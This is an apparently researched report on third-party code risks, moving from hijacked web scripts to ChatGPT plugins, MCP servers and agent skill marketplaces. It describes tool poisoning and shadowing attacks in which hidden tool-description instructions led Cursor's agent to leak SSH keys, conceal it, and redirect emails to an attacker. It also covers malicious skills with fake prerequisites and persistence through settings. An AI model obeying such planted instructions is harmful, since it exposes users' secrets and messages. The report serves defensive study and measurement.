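- An estimate of what visitors and banks lose to hijacked scripts, compared with what the scripts earn.
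- Cases in which sites neglected precautions that cost much less than the harm they would have prevented.
- Changes in behaviour when sites become liable for more of the harm. If sites removed scripts for that reason alone, they had previously been leaving part of the cost to others.

The British Airways breach provides some evidence of the second kind. In 2018, attackers altered the airline's own copy of a script. The ICO listed measures that could have prevented or limited the attack, such as stronger login checks. Wired-Gov's *ICO fines British Airways £20m for data breach* reports the ICO's view that none of them would have involved excessive cost or technical barriers. The airline objected that the regulator was judging with hindsight. The ICO also picks its cases after something has gone wrong, so its findings are weak evidence of whether the same measures would be worth their cost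 at an average site.

Other evidence is mixed. If sites weigh their own risks, those with more to lose should protect themselves better, and by one measure they do. Web Almanac found that 67% of the top 1,000 sites send X-Frame-Options, a header that stops other sites from displaying their pages in a frame, compared with 30% of all sites. But Lauinger and colleagues found vulnerable libraries on 52% of financial sites and 50% of government sites, the highest shares of any category. Slow approval of changes might partly explain these high shares. The polyfill.io tags that remain on tens of thousands of pages are harder to explain as a calculated risk, because they no longer do anything for the sites, whose owners have probably forgotten them.

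The market failure explanation is most convincing for pages where people enter card numbers or passwords, since one hijacked script there can harm visitors a lot. For a blog with a visitor counter, the risk may well have been worth taking for everyone.

### Defaults and pressure from large companies

Report URI compared ten years of daily scans of the million most popular sites. Protections that a browser maker or hosting company could turn on for everyone spread widely, while those that each site had to configure mostly stalled.

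| Protection | Who has to act | Use in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections (HTTPS) | Largely browser makers and hosting companies | 80.3% of sites; the number of sites has grown tenfold since 2015 |
| Encryption designed to resist quantum computers | Cloudflare and Google | 44% of sites |
| Automatic error reports from browsers | Cloudflare | 35% of sites, about 97% of them reporting to one Cloudflare address |
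| HSTS, which tells browsers to insist on encryption, in its full form | Each site | 21% of the sites that use HSTS at all |
| The strictest cookie settings | Each site | Under 1% of the sites that set cookies |
| The strongest CSP rule against script injection within the page | Each site | 0.2% of the sites with a CSP |

The comparison makes defaults look slightly more effective than they are, because the two groups of protections also differ in how hard they are to deploy. Cloudflare can change the encryption for hundreds of thousands of sites without knowing what is on their pages, whereas a strict CSP has to match the scripts on each page. Report URI, which sells tools for this work, calls keeping `unsafe-inline` "the rational choice" for a site that doesn't know all its inline scripts, since a wrong guess can break the page.

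Browser makers strongly influenced websites' use of encryption. Chrome, Firefox and Safari now try an encrypted connection first and often warn the visitor if there isn't one. The Web Almanac partly attributes the high use of HTTPS to this behavior. A warning may drive visitors away, which gives the site's owner a reason to adopt HTTPS.

Website builders can set headers for all their customers. About 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's builder send a CSP, compared with 21.9% of sites in general, although many of these policies may not restrict scripts.

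Google's refusal to run adverts for shops that used polyfill.io worked in a similar way to a browser warning. The script had mainly been a danger to visitors, but now the shops were losing customers because of it. It isn't clear how many shops removed the tag for this reason, because Cloudflare and the domain's registrar intervened in the same week.

### Rules for payment pages

The payment card industry has tried to make sites take more responsibility. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that accept cards. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) explains two rules about scripts:

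- Requirement 6.4.3 says that a business must authorise every script on a payment page, have a way to ensure its integrity, and keep an inventory with a written reason for each one.
- Requirement 11.6.1 says that it must have a system that alerts staff to unauthorised changes in the page's scripts and security headers. The system has to check at least weekly, unless the business's own risk analysis justifies a different interval.

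If a shop embeds a payment company's form in an iframe, the rules also cover the scripts on the shop's surrounding page. They don't cover a shop that sends customers to the payment company's own site.

The written reason may be the most useful part, because somebody has to explain why a chatbot needs to be on the page where people type their card numbers. Elliott's advice was to remove all third-party scripts from payment pages.

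The rules are weaker on scripts that change. Because providers often don't announce changes in advance, a business may authorise a change after it has happened. The rules require an alert but don't require blocking. A weekly check could have shortened the British Airways attack, which lasted about two weeks, but it would probably have missed the altered scripts at Browsealoud and Adform, which were gone within a day.

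The rules were optional for three years and became mandatory after 31 March 2025. Smaller businesses said the rules were hard to follow. As the PCI Security Standards Council's *Coffee with the Council Podcast* explains, the council removed both rules from the questionnaire for merchants that outsource all their card handling. These merchants must instead confirm that their site is not susceptible to script attacks, and they can rely on an assurance from their payment company. In effect, this moves much of the work to payment companies, which can do it for many merchants at once.

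### The British fines

The ICO fined British Airways £20 million in October 2020 and Ticketmaster £1.25 million the following month. Only the Ticketmaster fine was for a third party's script.

Ticketmaster blamed its supplier, Inbenta, which it said had promised in the contract to keep the chatbot free of malware, according to SCL's *Ticketmaster, chatbots and the ICO fine*. The ICO held Ticketmaster responsible anyway. Ticketmaster had also been slow to react. Wired-Gov's *ICO fines Ticketmaster UK Limited £1.25million* says the company took nine weeks from the first fraud alerts to start monitoring the traffic through its payment page. Decision Marketing's *Ticketmaster drops GDPR appeal and pays £1.25m fine* reports that Ticketmaster dropped its appeal three months after compensating more than a thousand customers.

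The British Airways case shows that a rule can exist for years without being followed. The 2018 card standard required businesses to check critical files for unauthorised changes at least weekly (ICO, 2020). The airline couldn't identify any measure that did this for its website's code. It also told the regulator that card breaches were an "unavoidable fact of life", which the ICO said trivialised a serious failure.

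The fines were fairly small. The ICO first proposed fining British Airways £183.39 million. Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines British Airways plc £20 million* describes later reductions from £30 million to £24 million for mitigating factors, and then to £20 million because of the pandemic. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the final fine was less than 1% of the airline's turnover. That is about £47 for each of the 429,612 people affected. Ticketmaster's fine was about 13p for each customer whose data was potentially exposed, although it covered only the last month of the breach.

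British Airways improved its security after the attack, but that is weak evidence that fines change how other companies behave. A company that expected a similar fine if attacked, but thought an attack unlikely, would have had little financial reason to give up a useful script.

### Six forecasts

The web's history suggests six forecasts for any system that lets people add outside code easily and is popular enough to attract attackers. The first and fifth depend most on incentives, so they should be less reliable where the person who adds the code also bears the loss and can judge the risk.

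1. **People will load code from more outside parties, and more of it will arrive indirectly.** Adding a component brings an immediate benefit, while removing one takes work and may break something. By 2016, a third of popular websites loaded files from parties they hadn't chosen. Growth may not last forever, since the median number of outside domains per page fell in 2025. The forecast is wrong if the number of outside parties per user stays flat while the system is spreading, or if users have directly chosen nearly all of them.

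2. **A few suppliers will dominate, but many poorly maintained ones will keep their users.** Google supplied half of the ten most popular scripts in 2012, yet even well-kept sites got about a quarter of their scripts from low-scoring providers. It would count against this forecast if use were spread evenly across suppliers, or if most users left a badly maintained supplier within a year or so of its problems becoming public.

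3. **Attackers will take over trusted components as well as publish new malicious ones.** A new component has to attract users, whereas a hijacked one already has them. polyfill.io came with hundreds of thousands of sites. If the system has been popular for several years and practically all the known attacks used components that were malicious from their first release, this forecast has failed.

4. **Reviewers and victims will see different content.** Attackers can switch the content after a review or pick their victims by device, location or time of day, as they did with adverts. Malicious components that reviewers catch are a poor test, because the ones that hide successfully won't be among them. A better test is to start with reports from victims. If most of the components responsible behave just as badly when a reviewer runs them, the forecast is wrong.

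5. **Optional protections will be rare, or most people will use them in their weakest form.** A strict setting takes effort and can break things, while the attack it prevents may never come. About a quarter of web pages use SRI, often for only some of their scripts, and 92% of CSPs with script rules contain `unsafe-inline`. This forecast fails if more than half of users or developers choose the strict form of a protection that is off by default.

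6. **Most improvement will come from defaults set by intermediaries.** A browser maker, hosting company or marketplace can protect everyone with one change, provided that the change suits nearly all of them. Protections that need a separate decision for each component will improve more slowly. The forecast is wrong if protections that people have to turn on themselves spread as fast as those that intermediaries turn on for them, or if changes in defaults do little to reduce successful attacks.

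## From ChatGPT plugins to MCP servers, 2023 to 2025

AI assistants accepted add-ons from outside developers years before MCP existed. Amazon opened its voice assistant, Alexa, to them in June 2015, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT in March 2023. Researchers who examined the two systems found several weaknesses that later appeared in MCP.

### Alexa's voice apps

Amazon calls Alexa's add-ons skills, but they have little in common with the instruction folders of the same name that agents load. A developer registers a spoken name for the skill and the kinds of request it can handle. When a user says the name, Alexa converts the speech into a structured request, sends it to the developer's code on a server and reads the reply aloud. Amazon reviews each skill before listing it.

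Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 different Alexa skills from the stores of seven countries (*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, 2021). They also submitted their own skills to test Amazon's review process. Amazon approved some registered under the names of Microsoft, Samsung and Ring, but flagged one registered under the name of Philips. The researchers attributed the inconsistency to different employees checking by hand.

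Developers had to repeat the review if they changed the list of requests, but not if they changed the code on the server. The researchers tested this with a trip planner. They registered a request that could receive a phone number and left it unused during the review. After Amazon approved the skill, they changed the code to prompt users for their phone numbers, supposedly to text them the itinerary.

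Names were another weak point, because 9,948 skills in the US store shared their spoken name with at least one other skill, and Alexa chose between them automatically. Yet despite the weak vetting, the researchers found no substantial malicious use of copied names, perhaps because most Alexa skills could do little except talk.

### ChatGPT plugins in 2023

A ChatGPT plugin was more like a remote MCP server than the bundles now called plugins in AI agents. It ran on its developer's server, and ChatGPT received only a description of the plugin and a specification of the requests it accepted. The developer wrote one description for people and another for the model, and the two could differ. When a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT loaded the one for the model into the context.

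Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, compiled a list of possible attacks under this arrangement. They started with known attacks on websites, phones and smart-home devices, then considered how plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, and how one plugin could attack another. To keep the list realistic, they read the descriptions and specifications of 268 plugins from OpenAI's store, installed those that looked risky and tested them in ChatGPT. They revised the list whenever a plugin revealed a new kind of attack or an attack turned out not to work.

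These were some of the main classes:

| What an attacker could do | Plugins with a relevant behaviour | One possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 | Show only the offers that earn the plugin's owner the most |
| Harvest users' data | 35 | Request the user's whole message when a few keywords would do |
| Take over a user's account with another service | 27 | Copy another plugin's name and description |
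| Capture every request on a topic | 14 | Tell the model to use this plugin for all such requests |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 | Mention a well-known shop in the description |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 | Put instructions to the model in the description |
| Take over a user's machine | 2 | Ask for the password to it |

Iqbal and colleagues counted plugins that had the potential to do harm, and they stress that the cause could be a bug or careless design. The counts therefore don't mean that dozens of plugins were attacking people.

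Some of the examples are still worrying. Two plugins offered to manage users' servers. ChatSSHPlug asked for the user's password or private key, and AutoInfra1 asked the user to add the plugin's own key to the server's list of approved logins. Both needed some access to do their job, but each gave a stranger full control of the machine. The store also listed two identical plugins called Upskillr from different developers, only one of whom seemed to run the service.

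AMZPRO, a ChatGPT plugin that helped people write Amazon product listings, is the best early example of MCP's problems. Its description included an instruction to reply only in English, probably for an innocent reason, but the instruction affected the whole conversation. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO enabled, it answered an Urdu question in English without calling the plugin.

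OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and said it would remove any that changed afterwards. Iqbal and colleagues thought the review was weak and doubted that OpenAI fully enforced its rules. When they reported their findings, OpenAI thanked them but replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. OpenAI later replaced plugins with Actions, a similar feature that developers build into customised versions of ChatGPT.

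### Why MCP spread so quickly

ChatGPT plugins worked only in ChatGPT, and other systems for building agents had their own formats. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who wants several AI applications to take payments through Stripe. Each application uses a different framework, so the developer has to rewrite the same Stripe tool for each one.

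Connecting 5 frameworks to 20 services might take 5 × 20, or 100, separate connectors. If they all use one protocol, each framework and each service has to support it only once, which takes 5 + 20, or 25, pieces of software. The difference grows as more frameworks and services adopt the protocol, which makes it more attractive to others.

Anthropic released MCP as an open standard in November 2024, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare adopted it within about six months. By May 2025, according to Hasan and colleagues, MCP's Python development kit had about 1.8 million downloads a week and its JavaScript kit about 6.9 million, or roughly 38 million a month combined. In July 2026, the MCP project reported nearly half a billion downloads a month, about 13 times as many, although that figure may cover more kits. Neither figure counts users, because automated systems download the same package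 repeatedly.

The number of servers also grew fast, but the counts are hard to compare:

- In March 2025, Anthropic's list had 343 servers, and Hasan and colleagues found another 1,556 projects on GitHub.
- In June 2025, VirusTotal (2025) searched GitHub with a different set of keywords and filters and found 17,845 likely server projects.
- *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found 8,401 valid projects in six marketplaces and classed more than half of them as low-value or abandoned.
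- Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries.

The last two studies appeared about a month apart, so growth can't explain their eightfold difference. The difference probably comes from which catalogues the researchers used and how strictly they defined a working server. Many servers also don't last. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of servers reachable over the internet, found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between scans about three days apart. A catalogue with tens of thousands of entries may therefore contain far fewer servers that anyone could rely on.

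### How a tool description can mislead a model

Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). It pointed out that the model reads a tool's full description while the user often sees only a short version, so an attacker can put instructions in the part the user doesn't see.

Instructions in a tool's description can take effect before the model calls the tool, because the description is already in the context when the model chooses its first action. If the description says the tool won't work without the contents of a certain file, the model may open that file before the call.

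This works because models have to follow some of the instructions in a tool's description. An honest description may say that the tool needs a date in a particular format, or that the user must log in first, and a model that ignored such instructions would often use the tool wrongly. Nothing in the format distinguishes these reasonable requirements from hostile ones.

Invariant Labs tried this on Cursor, the AI code editor, with a tool that added two numbers. The tool also had a text input, and its description contained instructions for the model to fill this input with the user's private SSH key and Cursor's MCP settings, which often contain passwords for other servers. The model was also instructed to conceal this by explaining how addition works. Cursor's agent read the files and passed them to the server.

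Cursor did ask the user to approve the tool call, but its dialog box showed a simplified summary. The key stayed hidden even when the user expanded the box, so the approval step offered little protection.

### One server can change how the agent uses another

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send emails and a malicious one that again had a tool for adding numbers. This time, the malicious tool's description contained an instruction about the trusted server's email tool. Supposedly for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. When the user asked Cursor to email a different recipient, the agent still sent the message to the attacker.

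Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent never had to call the malicious tool. The log would have contained only a call to the trusted email tool, with the wrong address among its inputs. The trusted server's code was unchanged, so checking it against a known hash would not have revealed the attack.

The same mechanism had appeared two years earlier, when the AMZPRO plugin changed the language of ChatGPT's replies without being used. With MCP, the agent could also have tools that send emails or read files, so the same influence could do much more damage. A tool description only has to influence the model, whereas a hostile script on a shared web page has to interfere with another script's code or data.

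Shadowing also makes the risk grow faster than the number of servers. If any server's description can affect the use of any other server's tools, a user with 5 servers has 5 × 4, or 20, ways for one to interfere with another. With 10 servers there are 90. Most of these will never matter, but they make it hard to judge a server on its own. A harmless calculator and a well-written email tool can both pass review, but a later change to the calculator's description can still redirect the emails.

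Iqbal and colleagues had suggested isolating plugins from one another, as browsers isolate sites. They recognised that this would limit how plugins sharing a conversation could usefully work together.

Invariant Labs, which sells protection against attacks like these, showed that both could work but didn't measure how often they succeed. It used one agent in spring 2025, and models have changed a lot since then, so the two experiments are poor evidence of how often a current model would follow instructions in a poisoned description.

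### What the first scans found

Hasan and colleagues are often cited for finding that 7.2% of MCP servers contain security vulnerabilities and 5.5% show tool poisoning. These percentages come from much smaller groups than the 1,899 servers they collected, but *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, attributes both to a study of 1,899 servers.

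To exclude toy projects, the researchers dropped every server with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like. This left 583 servers. They scanned the code with SonarQube, a general tool for finding programming faults, and found at least one vulnerability in 42 servers (7.2%). The most common fault, in 3.6% of servers, was a password or access key left in the code. The scan found no vulnerabilities in the official servers, which are maintained by the organisations whose services they connect to.

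These faults are mistakes, not attacks, and some have little to do with MCP. The five projects with more than five vulnerabilities each were larger products that had added an MCP server as a feature, and 85% of their faults were in deployment files.

The tool poisoning figure is much less certain. It comes from Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which can only scan a running server. Setting up each server took a lot of work, so the researchers picked 83 of the 583 at random and managed to scan 73. The tool flagged four of those, or 5.5%. With so small a sample, the true share of servers it would flag could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Hasan and colleagues also call these cases "potential" tool poisoning, since a suspicious description isn't proof of an attack.

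Li and Gao's larger study points to a lower rate. Their own scanner identified 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Out of all 67,057 servers, 18 would be about 0.03%, although the share would be higher if the scanner could analyse only some of them. The two tools probably also use different criteria for suspicious descriptions. In July 2026, *Rethinking MCP Security* (2026) still called the reliability of assessments based on such scanners unclear. The evidence suggests that poisoned descriptions were uncommon in public catalogues in 2025, but that nobody had a good estimate of the rate.

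The scanners also missed some risks that a person could see. While setting up the servers, Hasan and colleagues noticed that one for Apple's Notes app required access to the user's whole disk, and that another, for the game-making program Godot, approved sensitive operations automatically. mcp-scan flagged neither problem because it examined the tool descriptions and not the code.

*Exposed by Design* reports that 91.8% of the internet-facing servers it audited had no OAuth, the usual system for letting an application act for a logged-in user. Some of these servers may not need it, such as those that only provide public information. The report also found 687 tools that let a caller run commands on the server's machine without any access controls, which is harder to excuse. An attacker who took over such a machine could change what the server sends to every agent that uses it.

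### The fake Postmark server

In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets, had written an MCP server and put the code on GitHub. Postmark says it hadn't published the server on npm, the main JavaScript registry, so the obvious name was free for someone else to take.

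On 15 September, a developer with no connection to Postmark uploaded a copy of the genuine server to npm as postmark-mcp. Koi says the first 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line of code that secretly copied every email to an address at giftshop.club, a domain Koi connected to the same developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also identifies 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

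The user asked for an email, the model called the right tool with the right address, and the server sent the message and reported success. The extra recipient appeared only in the server's code, which the model doesn't normally see. The attack didn't involve tool poisoning, and the copies would have gone out even if the model were immune to prompt injection.

The security firm Snyk dates the package's first version to 15 September, only two days before the malicious one. This conflicts with the account from Koi, another security firm, which suggests that the tool had earned people's trust for months before its developer betrayed them. Given the short gap, the developer seems more likely to have released clean code first to make the package look safe than to have turned malicious later, though they never explained the change. Two clean days would still have been enough to fool anyone who inspected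 an early version and then accepted updates automatically, while a user who had pinned that version would have kept the clean code.

Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package. Snyk found it gone from npm by 25 September. Deleting it stopped new installations, but existing ones could keep copying emails until their users removed them. Texthelp could end the Browsealoud attack everywhere by taking one file offline, but the supplier of a local MCP server can't withdraw it that way because each user has a copy on their own machine.

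The number of downloads is fairly well established, but the harm isn't. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Koi reported about 1,500 a week, and since the package was available for only about ten days, these must be largely the same downloads. Koi then estimated the damage as follows:

1. About 20% of the 1,500 downloads were in active use, which gives 300 organisations.
2. Each organisation sent between 10 and 50 emails a day through the server.
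3. The attacker therefore received between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day.

Koi calls this a "guestimate". The 20% is an assumption, and if the true figure was 2%, the attacker received between 300 and 1,500 emails a day. Some downloads were of the clean versions, and others may have come from security scanners or from one developer installing the package several times. Koi, The Hacker News and Postmark don't identify any victims. But even the lower estimate could represent serious harm, because a single password reset or confidential invoice could have been valuable to the attacker.

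## Counting malicious skills in 2026

The fake Postmark server was a single package, but in early 2026 attackers began uploading malicious skills by the hundred. Researchers' estimates of the share of bad skills range from 0.16% to 46.8%, mostly because they counted different things.

### The first wave on ClawHub

Anthropic's Claude Code began supporting skills in October 2025, and by December two marketplaces listed over 40,000. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer and can often send messages from their accounts. Snyk (2026) found that daily submissions of new skills rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February. ClawHub had 18,412 skills by 9 March and more than 67,000 by the end of May.

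The first documented campaign used about 30 malicious skills. Koi, the firm that reported the fake Postmark server, then audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) reports that Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, a skill called google-workspace. The "Prerequisites" section of its SKILL.md said the skill needed a program called openclaw-agent and gave a link to a ZIP file and its password. The program was malware. The password kept automatic scanners from looking inside the file, but a user could enter it, and so could an agent that mistook the section for ordinary setup instructions.

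ClawHavoc is widely reported to have made up about 20% of ClawHub's skills. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces this figure to a statement by Cisco in March that the campaign had planted over 800 skills. But 800 is only about 4% of the 18,412 skills ClawHub had that month. The 20% figure is probably based on an older total, such as the nearly 4,000 skills Snyk had counted in early February.

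Other companies' totals for the same marketplace don't match either. The security firm Antiy reported 1,184 malicious skills. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count by another firm, Acronis.

### The main counts

Several groups have studied larger or better-defined samples. Liu and colleagues scanned skills for risky patterns in the study that also compared them with other kinds of add-on. Some of the same researchers then ran suspicious skills to see what they did (Liu, Chen and colleagues, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026). *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) is the technical report on Snyk's scan. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares flagged skills with the software projects that contained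 them. The antivirus company ESET (2026) ran the largest scan. The most recent sample is in VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

| Study | Sample | Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces | Code rules and language-model classifiers | Malice, carelessness or risky patterns | 26.1% |
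| Liu and colleagues, February | 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces | Scan, then a sandbox test of the 4,287 flagged skills, then review by two people | Deliberate abuse | 157 skills (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February | 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub | Scan, then review of some flagged skills | Confirmed malicious skills | 76 skills (1.9%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues, March | 2,887 cases that two scanners had already flagged | Comparison with the surrounding project | Cases in suspicious projects | 15 cases (0.52%) |
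| ESET, March to May | Nearly 900,000 skills | Automatic scan | Skills it classed as malicious | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
| Koc and colleagues, May | 67,453 ClawHub skills | Verdict by a language model, using three scanners | Malware and tools for abuse | 206 skills (0.3%) |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 skills that people submitted | Analysis of the submissions | Ways of hiding instructions from reviewers | Not a marketplace share, because people choose what to submit |

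The three large surveys that counted malicious skills, rather than merely risky ones, found that between 0.16% and about 0.3% of skills were malicious. Snyk's higher figure of 1.9% is unsurprising because it comes from ClawHub during the first wave. The three lower figures could be similar partly by luck, since each study defined malice differently. ESET's total, for instance, includes skills that use Mimikatz, a Windows password extractor that legitimate security testers also use.

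During its study, ESET's count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and its count of suspicious skills rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000. Both counts would have risen as the company scanned more skills, so they aren't clear evidence that the share of malicious skills increased.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Much of the confusion comes from the January study's 26.1% figure, because a "vulnerability" in that study could be code that steals passwords, a mistake that an attacker could exploit, or a pattern that might be dangerous, such as broad access to files. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish these. It flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, many of which presumably did what they were described as doing.

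The study also reported that 5.2% of skills had patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent. The February study covered the same two marketplaces and confirmed that 0.16% of skills were malicious. That figure is a minimum, because the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that their first scan had flagged, for up to 60 seconds at a time. A skill that waited longer before acting, or that detected the test machine, could have escaped detection. But the February study would have had to miss about 97% of malicious skills for all of the 5.2% to be malicious, so most of them probably were not.

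Snyk made a similar mistake in the headline of its announcement, which referred to "1467 Malicious Payloads" and to prompt injection in 36% of skills. In the technical report, 1,467 skills, or 36.8% of the sample, had security flaws, many of them minor. The scanner found prompt injection in only 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The figure to use for malicious skills is the 76 confirmed cases, though this too is a minimum because the team didn't have time to review every flagged skill.

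The 0.52% is a share of cases already flagged as high-risk, not of all skills. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills and sampled cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged as high-risk. A language model then read part of the GitHub project around each skill for context. Uploading files, for example, looks alarming by itself but is normal in a backup program. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases still looked suspicious.

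This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it probably makes the marketplaces look safer than they are:

- The sample left out ClawHub, where researchers had found most of the known malware, because its skills don't come with a GitHub project.
- A case counted as suspicious only if the project as a whole looked suspicious. A malicious skill in an otherwise innocent project would have passed.
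- Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them harmless. With so few checks, up to about 15% of the projects could still have been malicious.

Deleted skills also distort the counts. The January study excluded 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared, some possibly because they were malicious. Snyk used an archive that included skills removed from ClawHub, which raises its figure relative to the January study's.

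### Copies and campaigns

An attacker can publish the same malicious skill many times under different names. Snyk counted each copy separately. One account, zaycv, had published more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern.

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors. Two accounts published 569 of them, or 81%. In the February study by Liu and colleagues, one actor was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed cases, mostly imitations of well-known brands. A marketplace that removed a few accounts early could therefore have prevented most of the known malicious skills. But the counts may exaggerate this concentration, because a large campaign is easier to find than one careful attacker. Guo and colleagues increased this bias by searching for other skills from accounts they already knew.

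Copies can also come from people who don't know they are spreading malware. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that the firm AIR Security found in 487 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of a project that any GitHub user can make with a click. An analyst could fairly count this as one campaign or as 487 infected repositories.

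A user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on how often people install each skill, so none of these numbers measures it. One popular malicious skill does more harm than a thousand that nobody uses. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found one family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. Attackers can inflate download figures, so the real number of victims is unknown.

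The studies also disagree about how malicious skills work. Snyk found prompt injection in 91% of its 76 confirmed cases, while Guo and colleagues found almost none in their 703. They probably differ because Snyk counted any deceptive instruction to the agent, which would include a fake prerequisite. Guo and colleagues treated fake prerequisites as a way to deliver malware, and 86% of their samples used one.

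Only 12 of the 703 tried to take control of the agent itself. One, project-init, added a command to Claude Code's settings so that every later session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

### Three scanners on the same skills

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners that ClawHub uses on every skill in the marketplace that had a complete record on 31 May 2026. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

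VirusTotal's antivirus engines mostly look for known malware and dangerous web addresses. Static analysis searches a skill's code and text for patterns such as risky commands or exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines rules with a language model to judge whether the skill's instructions and permissions could be dangerous.

| Scanner | All 67,453 skills | 41,743 judged clean | 25,504 judged suspicious | 206 judged malicious |
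|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

At least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the marketplace. For 82% of these skills, only one scanner raised a flag. Just 468 were flagged by all three.

Chance alone would produce some of this agreement. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, so if its results were unrelated to VirusTotal's, it would have flagged about 2,545 of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged. It flagged 3,286.

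Koc and colleagues emphasise that no two scanners overlapped on more than 10.4% of the skills that either of them flagged. This figure slightly overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills as static analysis, so their overlap by this measure could not have exceeded about 13%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, so the two scanners agree moderately well on which skills are risky, although SkillSpector flags thousands more.

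The last column shows that SkillSpector flagged a smaller share of the malicious skills than of the clean ones. Koc and colleagues think this is because the malware was in files that SkillSpector doesn't fully examine. SkillSpector may also have produced no result for many of the malicious skills, which the study would count as no flag.

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced nearly all of the verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so the verdicts are not proof. VirusTotal's 72.8% can't be taken as a measure of its accuracy, because its own flags influenced the verdicts. A "malicious" verdict can also mean that a skill is a tool for abuse, even if it poses no direct danger to the person who installs it. For example, pkiv/browse openly offered to get past the tests that websites use to block bots.

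Other scanners disagree just as much. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and 33 by all five. The share of skills that marketplaces showed as suspicious ranged from 6% at SkillsDirectory to 46.8% at ClawHub, with Skills.sh at 23%. These shares depend on which scanner each marketplace chose as well as on its skills.

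### MalSkillBench

To measure how often a scanner is right, researchers need skills that they know to be good or bad. Guo and colleagues built such a test, called MalSkillBench, with 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Since the real malicious skills were so alike, they used a language model to make 3,214 of the malicious ones as follows:

1. They chose a type of attack, such as stealing passwords, and a place to hide it, such as a new script or a sentence in SKILL.md.
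2. The model, from which they had removed the training that makes it refuse such requests, adapted a known attack and inserted it into a harmless skill.
3. An agent used the skill in a sandbox that recorded the files it opened, the programs it started and the addresses it contacted. A second model judged attacks that left no such traces.
4. If the attack didn't work, the first model got feedback and up to three more attempts.

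Attacks through code worked 94.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% for prompt injection. Instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters worked 62.5% of the time. Text attacks are less reliable because the agent may ignore the instruction.

The researchers tested 12 detectors, counting different modes of the same tool separately. These are five of the results:

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
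|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full version | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Every detector in the study that caught most of the malicious skills also flagged hundreds of harmless ones. The paper is inconsistent about the best detector. Its summary says the detector caught 98.4% of code attacks but did far worse on prompt injection. In the full results, it caught 98.4% of all 3,944 malicious skills and missed 64. The test contains over a thousand prompt injections, so the two statements can't both be true.

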